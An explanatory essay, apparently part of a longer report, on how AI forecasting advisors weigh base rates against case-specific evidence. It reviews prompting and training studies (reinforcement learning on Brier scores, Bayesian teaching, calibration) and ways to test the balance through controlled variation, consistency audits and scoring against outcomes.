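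The ban exempts systems that help a human assess whether someone was involved in a crime, provided the assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity." This condition resembles the demand that evidence depend on what the defendant did. The ban would rule out an AI system that flagged people as likely offenders because of where they were born and how much they owed, but not one that helped a detective compare a suspect's movements with the time of a burglary.

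The Act's ban covers only tools that predict offending "solely" from profiling. It classes police tools that predict reoffending from more than profiling as high-risk, which means they are legal under strict conditions. A developer could therefore avoid the ban by adding a few facts about a person's conduct to a score that still depends mostly on the person's group. A regulator could test whether those facts matter by changing only them and measuring how much the score changes.

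## How can a model be trained to weigh the two?

Telling a language model to use base rates is the simplest way to change how it uses them, but this hardly improves its forecasts. Training on the outcomes of past questions works better, because it teaches the model how much each kind of evidence should change an estimate. However, the model also learns the base rate of its training questions, which may be wrong for the questions people later ask.

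### Instructions alone

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B). The models answered 100 yes-or-no questions that resolved in December 2024, after their training data ended. One prompt asked only for a probability, and the other 37 changed or added an instruction. The table shows how four of those 37 prompts changed the Brier score, where a minus sign means better forecasts.

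| Added instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Start from how often similar events have happened, then adjust | −0.011 |
| Estimate several reference classes and weight them | −0.004 |
| Start from a prior and update it by Bayes' rule for each new fact | +0.030 |

The models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, so the first two instructions improved them by about 5 or 6 percent. Neither gain was statistically significant in the main analysis. Both were significant in a simpler analysis, also planned in advance, but it treated four models' answers to the same question as unrelated, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

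The Bayesian instruction made the forecasts significantly worse in both analyses. The models' forecasts were on average 20 points away from 50 percent with this instruction and 13 points away with the plain prompt, so they became more extreme even though the models had no more information. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without being able to do it. The instruction also required a new estimate after each fact, which may have led the models to count related facts as separate evidence.

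A second study added longer prompts and two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. No prompt significantly improved the forecasts, and one written by superforecasters made them worse by 0.023.

The closest test on newer models involves predicting the size of effects, not whether an event will happen. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had six models, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra, predict the results of economics experiments from the researchers' advance plans. Telling the models to consider a reference class of earlier research made little difference. GPT-6 Astra's average squared error was already 39 percent lower than if it had simply predicted, for every experiment, the average effect found in the other papers. Stronger models may already compare a case with similar ones unprompted. GPT-6 Astra's predictions still regressed slightly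 too little toward the mean. When it predicted that one effect would be larger than another, the actual difference averaged about 86 percent of the predicted one.

### Learning from outcomes

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the attempts that earned higher rewards. For forecasting, the reward can be the negative Brier score. The model doesn't need to be told the right probability, because the Brier score is proper, which means that the correct probability earns the highest reward on average.

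Of the 240 restaurants with advance sales, 60 succeed. A model that gives each of them a 10 percent chance has an average Brier score of 0.210. At 60 percent the average is 0.310, and at 25 percent it is 0.188, the lowest possible when all of them get the same estimate. Training therefore pushes the model toward 25 percent for these restaurants and toward 5.3 percent for the rest. The model learns how much advance sales should matter without anyone working out a likelihood ratio.

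Rewarding a model for being on the right side of 50 percent would not teach it to weigh base rates against the facts of the case, because answers of 10, 25 and 49 percent would all get the same reward.

A model learns very little from one outcome. If a restaurant succeeds, an answer of 60 percent scores better than 25 percent, even if 25 percent was the correct probability. These errors cancel only over many cases that the model treats as similar, so the weighting it learns depends on which cases it groups together. This is the reference class problem again, except that the model now chooses the classes and nobody sees which ones it chose.

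### Missing evidence and misreported probabilities

A forecasting agent can fail because it didn't find the evidence or because it turned the evidence into the wrong probability. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained one model to find evidence and estimate probabilities from it, and measured the two errors separately.

Suppose half of the restaurants with advance sales are next to a large new office. Those next to the office have a 40 percent chance of success and the others have 10 percent. An agent that finds out about the advance sales but not about the office should say 25 percent. If it says 15 percent, its squared distance from the true chance is 0.25² for the first group and 0.05² for the second, which averages 0.0325. That total is exactly the sum of two parts:

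0.0325 = 0.15² (evidence not found) + 0.10² (probability misreported)

The first part is the distance between 25 percent and each group's true chance, and the second is the distance between 25 percent and the agent's answer. Training on the Brier score reduces the total, but the reduction can come from either part.

The researchers started with GLM-4.5-Air, an open model released in July 2025, and trained it on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The forecast dates ran from August 2025 to February 2026, after the model's release, so it could not have memorized the outcomes. *Forecast-Dojo* supplied the events and a way to replay them. On each forecast date, the model could search an archive of news articles published up to then, read them in full and run calculations before it answered.

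The table shows results for events from March to May 2026. Most questions had more than two options, and the score adds up the squared gaps for every option, so it runs from 0 to 2.

| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.771 | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| Untrained, with a belief-updating prompt | 0.671 | 0.592 |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
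| Trained on several dates per event | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 0.497 |

The belief-updating prompt comes from *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). It tells the model to estimate a base rate first and then revise a written record of its beliefs after each search. Its gain looks much larger than those from the one-sentence instructions, but this method averaged four attempts before scoring, while the other agents' attempts were scored individually. Averaging alone improves a score, so we can't tell how much the base rate contributed.

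Training brought GLM-4.5-Air close to a stronger model on the Forecast-Dojo questions, though market prices were still well ahead, with a score of 0.498.

To find out where the improvement came from, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the untrained and trained agents had each found. They then had both models forecast from each set without searching.

| Who made the forecast | Articles the untrained agent found | Articles the trained agent found | No articles |
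|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| Trained model | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

Better articles improved the score by about 0.015. Reporting better probabilities from the same articles improved it by about 0.06, roughly four fifths of the total gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra also did slightly better with the trained agent's articles.

Part of the reporting gain did not come from weighing evidence better. Without articles, the untrained model scored worse than it would have by giving every option the same probability, and training improved its score by 0.035. The model may have learned to be less confident when it knows little, or learned what usually happens in Polymarket questions. The remaining gain of about 0.025 suggests that it also learned to judge articles better.

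### Several forecasts of one event

Each training event appeared on about four dates, and every forecast was scored against the same outcome. The right forecast can still change between dates. About a fifth of the events that look 20 percent likely a month ahead will happen, and some of the events in that group will look 70 percent likely by the last week. Both figures can be right, and training at both stages can teach a model to move further from the base rate as evidence accumulates.

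Training on several dates per event instead of one helped most with early forecasts. It improved the score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the end and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days. The comparison isn't quite even, because although both versions had the same number of training updates per step, using several dates also gave the model nearly four times as many different situations to learn from.

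Letting the agent carry notes from one date to the next did not help. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because training never rewarded the agent for writing notes that improved later forecasts.

### How a routine adjustment distorts the probability

AlphaBet uses GRPO, a popular training method in which the model attempts each question several times (here 16). GRPO subtracts the average reward for those attempts from each attempt's reward, so that better-than-average attempts become more likely. The standard version then divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards, but Ye and colleagues left out this step because it can change which probability the model learns to report.

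Suppose an event has a 20 percent chance of happening, and a model estimates 15 percent in half of its attempts and 25 percent in the other half. The average estimate is correct, so training should not change it.

| | Event happens (20% of the time) | Event doesn't happen (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for saying 15% | −0.7225 | −0.0225 |
| Reward for saying 25% | −0.5625 | −0.0625 |
| Better answer | 25%, by 0.16 | 15%, by 0.04 |

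When the event happens, training pushes the model toward the higher answer four times as strongly as it pushes toward the lower answer when the event doesn't happen. But the event happens only a quarter as often as it doesn't, so the two pushes cancel on average (0.2 × 0.16 = 0.8 × 0.04).

Dividing by the standard deviation makes both gaps the same size, because the rewards are four times as spread out when the event happens. The push toward the lower answer is still four times as common but is no longer weaker, so the model's answers drift down. For a large group of attempts like these, Ye and colleagues' formula implies that the training target becomes 5.9 percent instead of 20. The target falls further as the answers fall. If the event had an 80 percent chance, the answers would drift toward 100 in the same way.

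With more than two options, the division can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between options. In the experiments, it made forecasts too extreme. When the researchers trained with a logarithmic score, the final Brier score was worse with the division (0.779) than without it (0.687). The models ranked the right option first about equally often either way, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

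### Learning from an ideal Bayesian

A model can also learn from answers that already weigh the evidence correctly. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026), Qiu, Sha and colleagues used a program that follows Bayes' rule as the teacher.

The assistant's task is to recommend flights to a user whose preferences are unknown. In each of five rounds, it is given three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, recommends one, and then learns which one the user prefers. The program starts with a probability for every possible set of preferences, raises the probability of those that fit the user's choice, and recommends the flight with the highest expected value to the user. One copy of a language model trains on the program's recommendations and another on the flights the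 user preferred.

The program is often wrong in early rounds because it has seen few choices, but its answers are better training data than the true answers. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) retested the models from that research. The version of Gemma 2 9B trained on the program's answers agreed with its recommendation 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the version trained on the true answers. Before either kind of training, the model agreed about a third of the time, as it would by guessing.

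A model trained to imitate the program will naturally agree with it more, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also used the activity in each model's layers to estimate its beliefs about the user. The imitating model's beliefs were closer to the program's, and it made better use of them when choosing a flight. When it disagreed with the program, it also gave less probability to the flight the program ranked last (17 percent, compared with 26 for the other version).

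Training on the program's answers probably works better because true answers depend partly on luck. In the first round nobody can know that this user hates early flights, but training on the true answer still treats the evening flight as the one the model should have picked. The program's answer depends only on what the choices so far have revealed. For the restaurant, a teacher with the right probability could similarly state 25 percent once, while a model learning from outcomes would need about 75 similar restaurants to estimate it with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

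The method works only for problems where someone can write down the prior and the likelihoods. People can do this for invented flights and for the protein puzzles described earlier, but nobody can write a correct Bayesian program for noodle bars. If the program's prior or likelihoods are wrong, the model trained on it will learn the same mistake.

### Adjusting forecasts after training

Developers can also leave the model alone and correct its forecasts. They collect past forecasts and outcomes, then fit a rule such as

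corrected odds = c × (stated odds)^b

A value of b above 1 moves forecasts away from 50 percent, and a value below 1 moves them toward it. A value of c below 1 lowers every forecast. Platt scaling, an older method from machine learning, fits both numbers when applied to the logarithm of the odds. Bridgewater's correction for hedging corresponds to b = 1.73 and c = 1.

A rule like this can't separate two restaurants that received the same forecast. If the model gives both 25 percent when it should give one 40 percent and the other 10, the rule will change both forecasts to the same new number.

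Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, avoid this problem by using a second, small language model that reads both the question and the forecast. They trained it on the outcomes of 7,824 resolved questions from Metaculus and Polymarket and on people's forecasts for them. Its corrected forecasts were generally more accurate and better calibrated than those from older correction methods or from models trained specifically to forecast.

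The small model also estimates how uncertain its probability is. A forecast of 60 percent could carry the weight of 50 past cases or of only 5, in the sense used earlier for shrinkage. If ten new cases arrive with four successes, the first forecast should fall only to 57 percent, while the second should fall to 47. The model can hardly learn this difference from outcomes alone, because each question resolves once and both forecasts give the same chance of yes. Dai and colleagues therefore use the spread of human forecasts as a guide. This spread can mislead when people agree only because they have all read the same article. In their tests, however, the resulting uncertainty estimate predicted errors better than the language model's stated confidence.

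### When the training questions have a different base rate

A model trained on outcomes also learns how often the answer was yes in its training questions. Suppose half of those questions resolved yes, and the model correctly learned to assign yes a 60 percent probability given a certain kind of evidence. If only one in ten questions resolves yes in actual use, 60 percent is far too high for the same evidence.

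Bayes' rule gives the correction. The learned odds equal the training set's prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence, so dividing by the training odds leaves the likelihood ratio. Multiplying by the prior odds in use then gives the new posterior:

corrected odds = learned odds × (prior odds in use / prior odds in training)

Here, dividing the learned odds of 3:2 by the training odds of 1:1 gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Multiplying that by the prior odds of 1:9 gives corrected odds of 1:6, or a probability of about 14 percent.

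Counting cases gives the same result. Suppose the evidence appears in 30 percent of cases that resolve yes and 20 percent of cases that resolve no. If the training set has 500 of each, the evidence appears in 150 yes cases and 100 no cases, so 60 percent of the cases with the evidence resolve yes. If the model is then used on 100 yes cases and 900 no cases, the evidence appears in 30 yes cases and 180 no cases, so about 14 percent of the cases with the evidence resolve yes.

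The correction assumes that only the mix of yes and no cases has changed, and that each kind looks the same in training as in use. The way people select training questions often breaks this assumption. *Forecast-Dojo* removes events whose actual outcome the market already considered nearly certain, and events whose price barely moved. This makes sense for practice, but it removes many of the dull cases in which nothing was ever likely to happen. The remaining no cases are more eventful, so their evidence may look more like the evidence in yes cases than it would in ordinary life. The likelihood ratio of 1.5 and the corrected 14 percent would then both be too low for ordinary questions.

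The model may also have allowed for the lower base rate already. If it recognizes from the wording that a question concerns a small-town restaurant, it may answer 14 percent before any correction. Applying the formula would then cut this to 1.8 percent. Even if the two base rates differ, a developer should therefore check whether the model's forecasts in use are too high on average before applying the formula.

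### Too few outcomes to learn from

Replaying past events lets a model practice without waiting for new ones to resolve, but it only works for events whose outcomes are already known. In AlphaBet's training set, the median forecast was made eight days before the event closed, a much shorter period than the five years a founder wants to know about.

Old records would help only partly. A language model's training text may not show which of the restaurants that opened in 2019 later closed, but it covers the pandemic that followed. The model could learn to predict failure from the opening date, which would be useless for a restaurant opening now. Each new model is also trained on more recent text, which may cover the aftermath of events that were safe to use for training the previous model.

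Rare events are even harder, because a thousand training events that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance will include only about one occurrence. The Brier score also gives little penalty for errors in small probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, predicting 1 percent when the true probability is 0.1 percent adds only 0.00008 to the expected score, while predicting 35 percent when it is 25 percent adds 0.01.

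A logarithmic score penalizes such mistakes more, but the penalty is infinite if an event happens after the model gave it zero probability. Ye and colleagues avoided this in their logarithmic runs by treating any probability below 0.1 percent as 0.1 percent when the event happened. They show that the score is then no longer proper, because a model that estimates a 0.05 percent chance gets the best expected score by reporting zero. The prompt in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* avoids extreme errors by limiting answers to between 5 and 95 percent, so the lowest answer it allows for a 1 in 1,000 event is 50 times too high.

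In some fields, outcomes are recorded only for selected cases, as with the lender described earlier, or not at all. Users seldom tell a chatbot what their headache turned out to be. Developers can train a model on questions with known answers and hope that its habits carry over to these fields. AlphaBet's improvement on FutureX is only modest support for this, because the training questions and the FutureX questions are both about events that newspapers cover.

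Human estimates could fill the gap, as they partly do in Dai and colleagues' method, but a model trained on them would learn people's mistakes too. For example, a model trained on estimates from the primary care practitioners in the mammogram survey would start by overestimating how common breast cancer is.

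## How can the balance be tested?

A developer who has trained or instructed an advisor to weigh base rates against the facts of a case still has to check that it does. Some tests only compare the advisor's answers with one another, so they can take just an afternoon and work even for questions that won't resolve for years. Tests that compare the answers with what happened are slower, but only they can show that the advisor's inputs were right.

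### Changing one thing at a time

The simplest test works like the question about lawyers and engineers. The tester asks for a probability, then asks again in a new conversation, changing only the base rate. For example, the advisor might give a restaurant a 60 percent chance of success when the base rate is 10 percent, and a 70 percent chance when it is 50 percent. The likelihood ratio again cancels out when the two answers are compared, so the tester doesn't need to know it.

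The comparison is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The earlier formula with two weights then becomes a sum:

log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

Both weights, a for the base rate and b for the evidence, should be 1. Raising the base rate from 10 to 50 percent adds 2.20 to its log-odds. The advisor's answer rose only from 60 to 70 percent, which adds 0.44 to its log-odds, so its weight on the base rate is 0.44/2.20, or 0.2. If 60 percent was right the first time, the second answer should have been 93 percent.

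A tester can measure how much weight an advisor gives the evidence by keeping the base rate fixed and varying the evidence, whose strength must be known. The table shows how five advisors would answer three versions of a question.

| Advisor | Base rate 10%, ratio 3 | Base rate 50%, ratio 3 | Base rate 10%, ratio 9 | Weight on base rate | Weight on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 25% | 75% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
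| Neglects the base rate | 66% | 75% | 85% | 0.2 | 1 |
| Under-updates | 16% | 63% | 25% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Makes both errors | 53% | 63% | 66% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Repeats the base rate | 10% | 50% | 10% | 1 | 0 |

An advisor that only repeats the base rate will score perfectly on how it weights the base rate, so a tester also needs to measure how it weights the facts of the case. The tester can't detect base-rate neglect with the middle version, because prior odds of 1:1 don't affect the answer at any weight.

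Answers vary from one attempt to the next, so researchers ask many versions of a question and use regression to estimate the weights on the prior and the evidence. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) used a wheel of fortune to set the prior probabilities of two urns and a colored ball drawn from one of them as the evidence. GPT-4, Claude-1 and other models of the time gave much more weight to the prior than to the evidence. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) found the opposite in an experiment with people, whose average weights were 0.68 on the prior and 2.2 on the evidence. Those weights would raise the estimated chance of success for the restaurant with advance sales from 25 percent to 71 percent.

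Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much weight models give to their initial preferences among answers when they receive new evidence. For example, a model given 4 × 28 + 15 already favors some answers before a calculator wrongly reports 137 (the answer is 127). The model should keep that preference at full weight (1) and add the evidence from the calculator's report. On arithmetic problems, nine models gave their earlier preference a weight between 0.20 and 0.65. A weight of 0.4 reduces a 9 to 1 preference for the right answer to 2.4 to 1, even before adding the evidence from the report.

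The *CogBench* models relied too much on the prior and these models too little, so one test isn't enough to predict how a model will behave elsewhere. Kawada and Kellis also found that the weight given to the prior depends on the combination of model and subject. A developer should therefore test an advisor on the kinds of questions its users ask.

### When nobody knows how strong the evidence is

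The weight an advisor gives to evidence is harder to measure for ordinary facts, because nobody has measured their likelihood ratios. A tester may still know whether a fact should raise or lower the probability. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) adds one sentence whose expected effect the researchers fixed in advance, then measures whether the model's probability moves in the right direction and how far. It also varies how the sentence presents the information and how the researchers ask the question. A founder's advisor should change its estimate more for "the lease is cheap" than for "a neighbor heard that the lease is cheap", even if nobody can say exactly how much. *BASIL* used a similar comparison to distinguish flattery from reasonable updating.

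Another option is to ask the model for its own likelihood ratio and check whether its answers follow from that ratio. This fails if the model assigns the evidence zero probability under one of the outcomes, because the ratio is then infinite. In the pilot and flight attendant task in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, more than 90 percent of the ratios from GPT-4o and Claude were infinite, compared with about 24 percent of people's. The researchers therefore had to drop a planned comparison for the models.

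A model can also apply its own ratio exactly and still be wrong. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far models' updates departed from Bayes' rule, using what they call the information processing gap. Some ways of asking produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others led the models to use a rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often did better on the task, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the models' underlying probabilities were wrong. For example, suppose an advisor uses a ratio of 6 for advance sales when the true ratio is 3. If it gives its own ratio a weight of 0.6, its estimate will be close to the correct 25 percent, while an advisor that follows Bayes' rule exactly will estimate 40 percent. A low weight on the advisor's own ratio is therefore a reason to check its inputs before raising the weight.

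The two-weight test can also miss a mistake about how common the evidence is, such as overlooking that nearly all restaurants have a website, whether they succeed or fail. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) gives the frequency of the evidence its own weight, but that weight cancels out when someone compares an outcome with its opposite. To detect the mistake, a tester would have to vary how common the evidence is and ask how strongly it suggests each outcome separately.

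### Measuring the strength of a stereotype

Many tests of base-rate neglect rely on stereotypes, as in the question about Jack. In *Using Large Language Models to Estimate Belief Strength in Reasoning*, Beucler, Purcell and colleagues developed a way to measure how strong these stereotypes are. They had GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 rate from 0 to 100 how well each of 66 adjectives describes the typical member of each of 58 groups, such as librarians or clowns. They divided each rating by 100 and treated the result as the probability that a member of the group has the trait. The strength of a stereotype is the natural logarithm of the ratio between two groups' ratings. If "nerdy" gets 80 for computer programmers and 10 for construction workers, the ratio is 8 and the strength is 2.08.

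Combining every adjective with every pair of groups produced 109,098 test items. In a sample of 100 ratings, GPT-4's ratings correlated .88 with the average ratings of 50 people, which made GPT-4 about as good a guide as the average of four or five people. In a second experiment, 151 people solved problems that gave both a base rate and an adjective. They chose the stereotyped group more often when the measured strength of the stereotype was higher.

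The researchers then graded 88 items from an earlier study that had treated them all as strong. The strengths ran from 0.02 to 2.17, or likelihood ratios of 1.02 to 8.8. The weakest item was about whether a helpful person was a consultant or an aerobics instructor, and the strongest was about whether a loud person was a high school coach or a librarian. A tester who assumed both were strong would wrongly accuse an advisor of ignoring evidence on the weakest item. A model might also seem to improve after training only because the items used after training had weaker stereotypes.

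However, a typicality rating measures how well a trait fits people's idea of a group, not how common the trait is in that group. People may rate "loud" as very typical of coaches even if most coaches are quiet. The ratings are useful for sorting items from weak to strong evidence and for keeping that strength constant while the base rate changes, but I would not rely on them to calculate the exact weight an advisor gives the evidence. They also reflect beliefs in the United States and Canada, so items for other countries need new ratings.

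### Do related answers agree?

A tester can also check whether an advisor's answers could all be true together, without waiting for any outcomes. Suppose the advisor says that 10 percent of new restaurants succeed, that 24 percent have advance sales, and that a new restaurant with advance sales has a 60 percent chance of success. Then 14.4 percent of new restaurants (60 percent of 24 percent) would both have advance sales and succeed, which is more than the 10 percent that succeed in total. At least one answer must be wrong, and in this case the advisor has neglected the base rate.

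*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) turns this idea into a general audit. It treats a model's forecasts of related events as prices and calculates the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. In a simple example from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 percent chance of winning the presidency. As with the Taiwan forecasts, a trader could profit whatever happened.

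In the audit, inconsistency was common and often large, and models differed more in consistency than in accuracy. The results depended strongly on how the researchers asked for the forecasts. Similarly, models contradict themselves more across separate conversations than within one. A developer should therefore run the audit the way people will use the advisor.

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) uses a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti to explain what a perfect result means. According to the theorem, a trader can't guarantee a profit if and only if the forecasts fit some single set of probabilities. No further test of rationality could then find fault with the same answers, but that set of probabilities may describe the world badly.

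Another check is whether an advisor's estimates drift in a predictable direction. A rational advisor expects no change on average, because if it expected to say 40 percent tomorrow, it should say 40 percent today. Before asking about advance sales, for example, an advisor whose estimate is 10 percent should expect a 24 percent chance of rising to 25 percent and a 76 percent chance of falling to 5.3 percent, which average out to about 10. If an advisor's high estimates usually fall and its low ones usually rise, it is giving its earlier estimates too little weight. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied this check to models that were choosing experiments. The models seem to have discarded most of their prior beliefs after seeing the first results.

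Consistency may also indicate accuracy. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* compared nine AI agents on 1,430 questions. A reviewing model looked for forecasts that were hard to reconcile, such as an 8 percent chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine and a 7 percent chance that it invades Austria, and adjusted them. The adjustments moved the most consistent agent's forecasts by 0.96 points per question and the least consistent agent's by 2.04. These were also the most and least accurate agents, and the rankings by consistency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.85.

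The repairs improved all nine agents' Brier scores, four of them significantly, though by no more than about 0.003. But the repairs relied on the reviewing model's common sense about the world as well as on logic, so the measure may partly compare each agent with another forecaster. Paleka and colleagues' purely logical repairs made forecasts pass the targeted checks but did not improve accuracy or results on other checks. Repairing contradictions therefore cannot replace better information. Training on outcomes may improve both accuracy and consistency, since *Revealed Rationality* cites research in which such training also made forecasts more consistent.

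### Does the advisor beat the base rate?

Once outcomes are available, the first comparison is with an advisor that always gives the base rate:

skill = 1 − (advisor's Brier score / base rate's Brier score)

An advisor that gives all 1,000 restaurants a 10 percent chance is calibrated but doesn't distinguish between them, so its skill is zero. One that gives restaurants with advance sales a 60 percent chance has a skill of about −25 percent. Even an advisor that used the advance sales perfectly would have a skill of only 8 percent, so a low score may just mean that the available facts are weak evidence.

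Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, made this comparison for six older models, which saw only the wording of Polymarket questions. On questions resolved after June 2025, always giving the base rate would have scored 0.216. Four Claude models did better, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192, a skill of 11 to 15 percent. Qwen2.5 32B was not clearly better than the base rate, and the 7B version was worse.

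Even that modest skill may not come from judging individual cases. The questions covered nine subjects, such as sports and weather, but the comparison used one base rate for all of them. A forecaster that knew only how often each kind of question resolves yes might have beaten that single rate. A stricter test would use the best base rate available for each question, but the tester would again have to choose a reference class. Some questions resolved before the end of Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data, so that model may have seen the answers.

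Checking calibration within subgroups reveals the problem with the advisor that always says 10 percent, because its forecasts for restaurants with advance sales are 15 points too low. The most useful subgroups are cases with strong evidence in one direction. But small subgroups can mislead. On only 34 geopolitics questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 and Opus 4.1 scored 0.102.

Calibration also doesn't measure whether answers are consistent with each other. Matta, Naphade and Zou found in *Rethinking LLM Confidence* that common ways of measuring a model's confidence could look well calibrated and still break the rules of probability.

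### Checking each adjustment

An advisor may have good overall skill and still make some kinds of adjustment badly. To find out which, an auditor needs a record of each step. This one covers the noodle bar with advance sales and a new office across the street:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome and deadline | Earns back the investment within five years |
| Reference class | New restaurants in the region |
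| Size of the class | 1,000 restaurants, 100 successes |
| Starting figure | 10% |
| First adjustment | Odds × 3 for advance sales, found in 60% of successes and 20% of failures |
| Second adjustment | Odds × 2 for the new office, a guess, confirmed in planning records |
| Considered but not counted | The founder's confidence, which rests on the same advance sales |
| Final figure | 40% |

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AuditForecast that keeps a similar record. The system first looks for a suitable quantitative model, such as one based on past returns for a question about a share price, and uses it to calculate a starting probability. It then looks for facts that the model leaves out. A scope check removes facts that the starting probability already reflects, and an independence check merges or drops facts that share a cause.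 The program then multiplies the odds by a factor for each remaining fact.

With GPT-5.4, the system scored 0.1225 on Polymarket questions, compared with 0.1342 for the same model searching and reasoning freely and 0.1494 for market prices. The researchers also used the record to score the starting figures separately. The adjustments improved the score for all three models tested, on all three sets of questions. This comparison somewhat favors the adjustments, because the system left some facts out of the starting figure to be added later.

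An auditor can do the same for one kind of adjustment. Suppose an advisor raised its estimated chance of success for 200 restaurants from 10 to 25 percent because of advance sales, and 30 of them succeeded. The adjustment made the forecasts slightly worse, raising the Brier score from 0.130 to 0.138. The 15 percent success rate implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 for advance sales, rather than the 3 implied by the advisor's adjustment, and the advisor can use the lower ratio next time.

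### Do the written reasons explain the answer?

A record is less useful if the reasons in it did not produce the answer. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) found that models chose as though they had stable priorities, but had limited ability to say which features drove their choices. Kawada and Kellis found a wider gap on logic problems. Models that correctly rejected a suggested answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93 to 100 percent of the time when solving the problem. When the researchers changed a model's answer by intervening inside the network, its stated verdict could then change to match.

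A program calculates AuditForecast's final figure from its multipliers, but a model could settle on 40 percent first and then choose multipliers that produce it. To guard against this, a developer can ask for each multiplier in a separate conversation that doesn't mention the starting figure or the other facts.

An auditor can also delete a fact and ask again. If advance sales tripled the odds, removing those sales from the noodle bar's description should lower the estimate from 40 to 18 percent. If the estimate stays at 40, something else produced it. Adding an irrelevant detail, such as the color of the chairs, should not change the estimate. These tests show what affects the answer, whether or not the written explanation is accurate.

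### What the tests can miss

Most test items are much simpler than real requests. They give the model a single adjective or a stated likelihood ratio, while a founder asking for advice may talk for an hour. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* found that models' updates matched Bayes' rule less well as an interaction went on, so a model that passes short tests may still fail in a long conversation.

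A model may also recognize a test, even one less famous than the question about Jack. An unfamiliar problem with neat percentages looks like an exercise, which can prompt a model to apply Bayes' rule when it otherwise wouldn't. A better test takes an ordinary conversation and changes one figure in it, such as the survival rate in a search result. It is worth repeating after any attempted fix, because a fix can lower accuracy. In *CogBias*, warning three older models that rules of thumb can mislead them lowered their accuracy on judgment problems by 4.4 percent.

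Tests on past events have a different weakness, since the model may have had access to the outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2026) describes many ways for later information to leak into such tests, and warns that good results may not carry over to real forecasting. As with training on old records, the problem is worse for longer-range forecasts, so consistency checks may be the only quick test for ten-year questions.

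Small differences between advisors also take many questions to detect. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. With 1,430 questions, FutureSearch could not distinguish between the agents ranked second to fifth.

Forecasts of rare events are the hardest to test. Suppose one advisor gives each of 100 similar events a 1 percent chance and another gives each a tenth of that, 0.1 percent. If none happens, that result is only about 2.5 times as likely under the lower figure. Pooling forecasts of different kinds of rare event helps. If an advisor gives each of 2,000 events a 1 percent chance, about 20 should happen. If only two do, the forecasts were too high on average, though the total can't show which ones were wrong.
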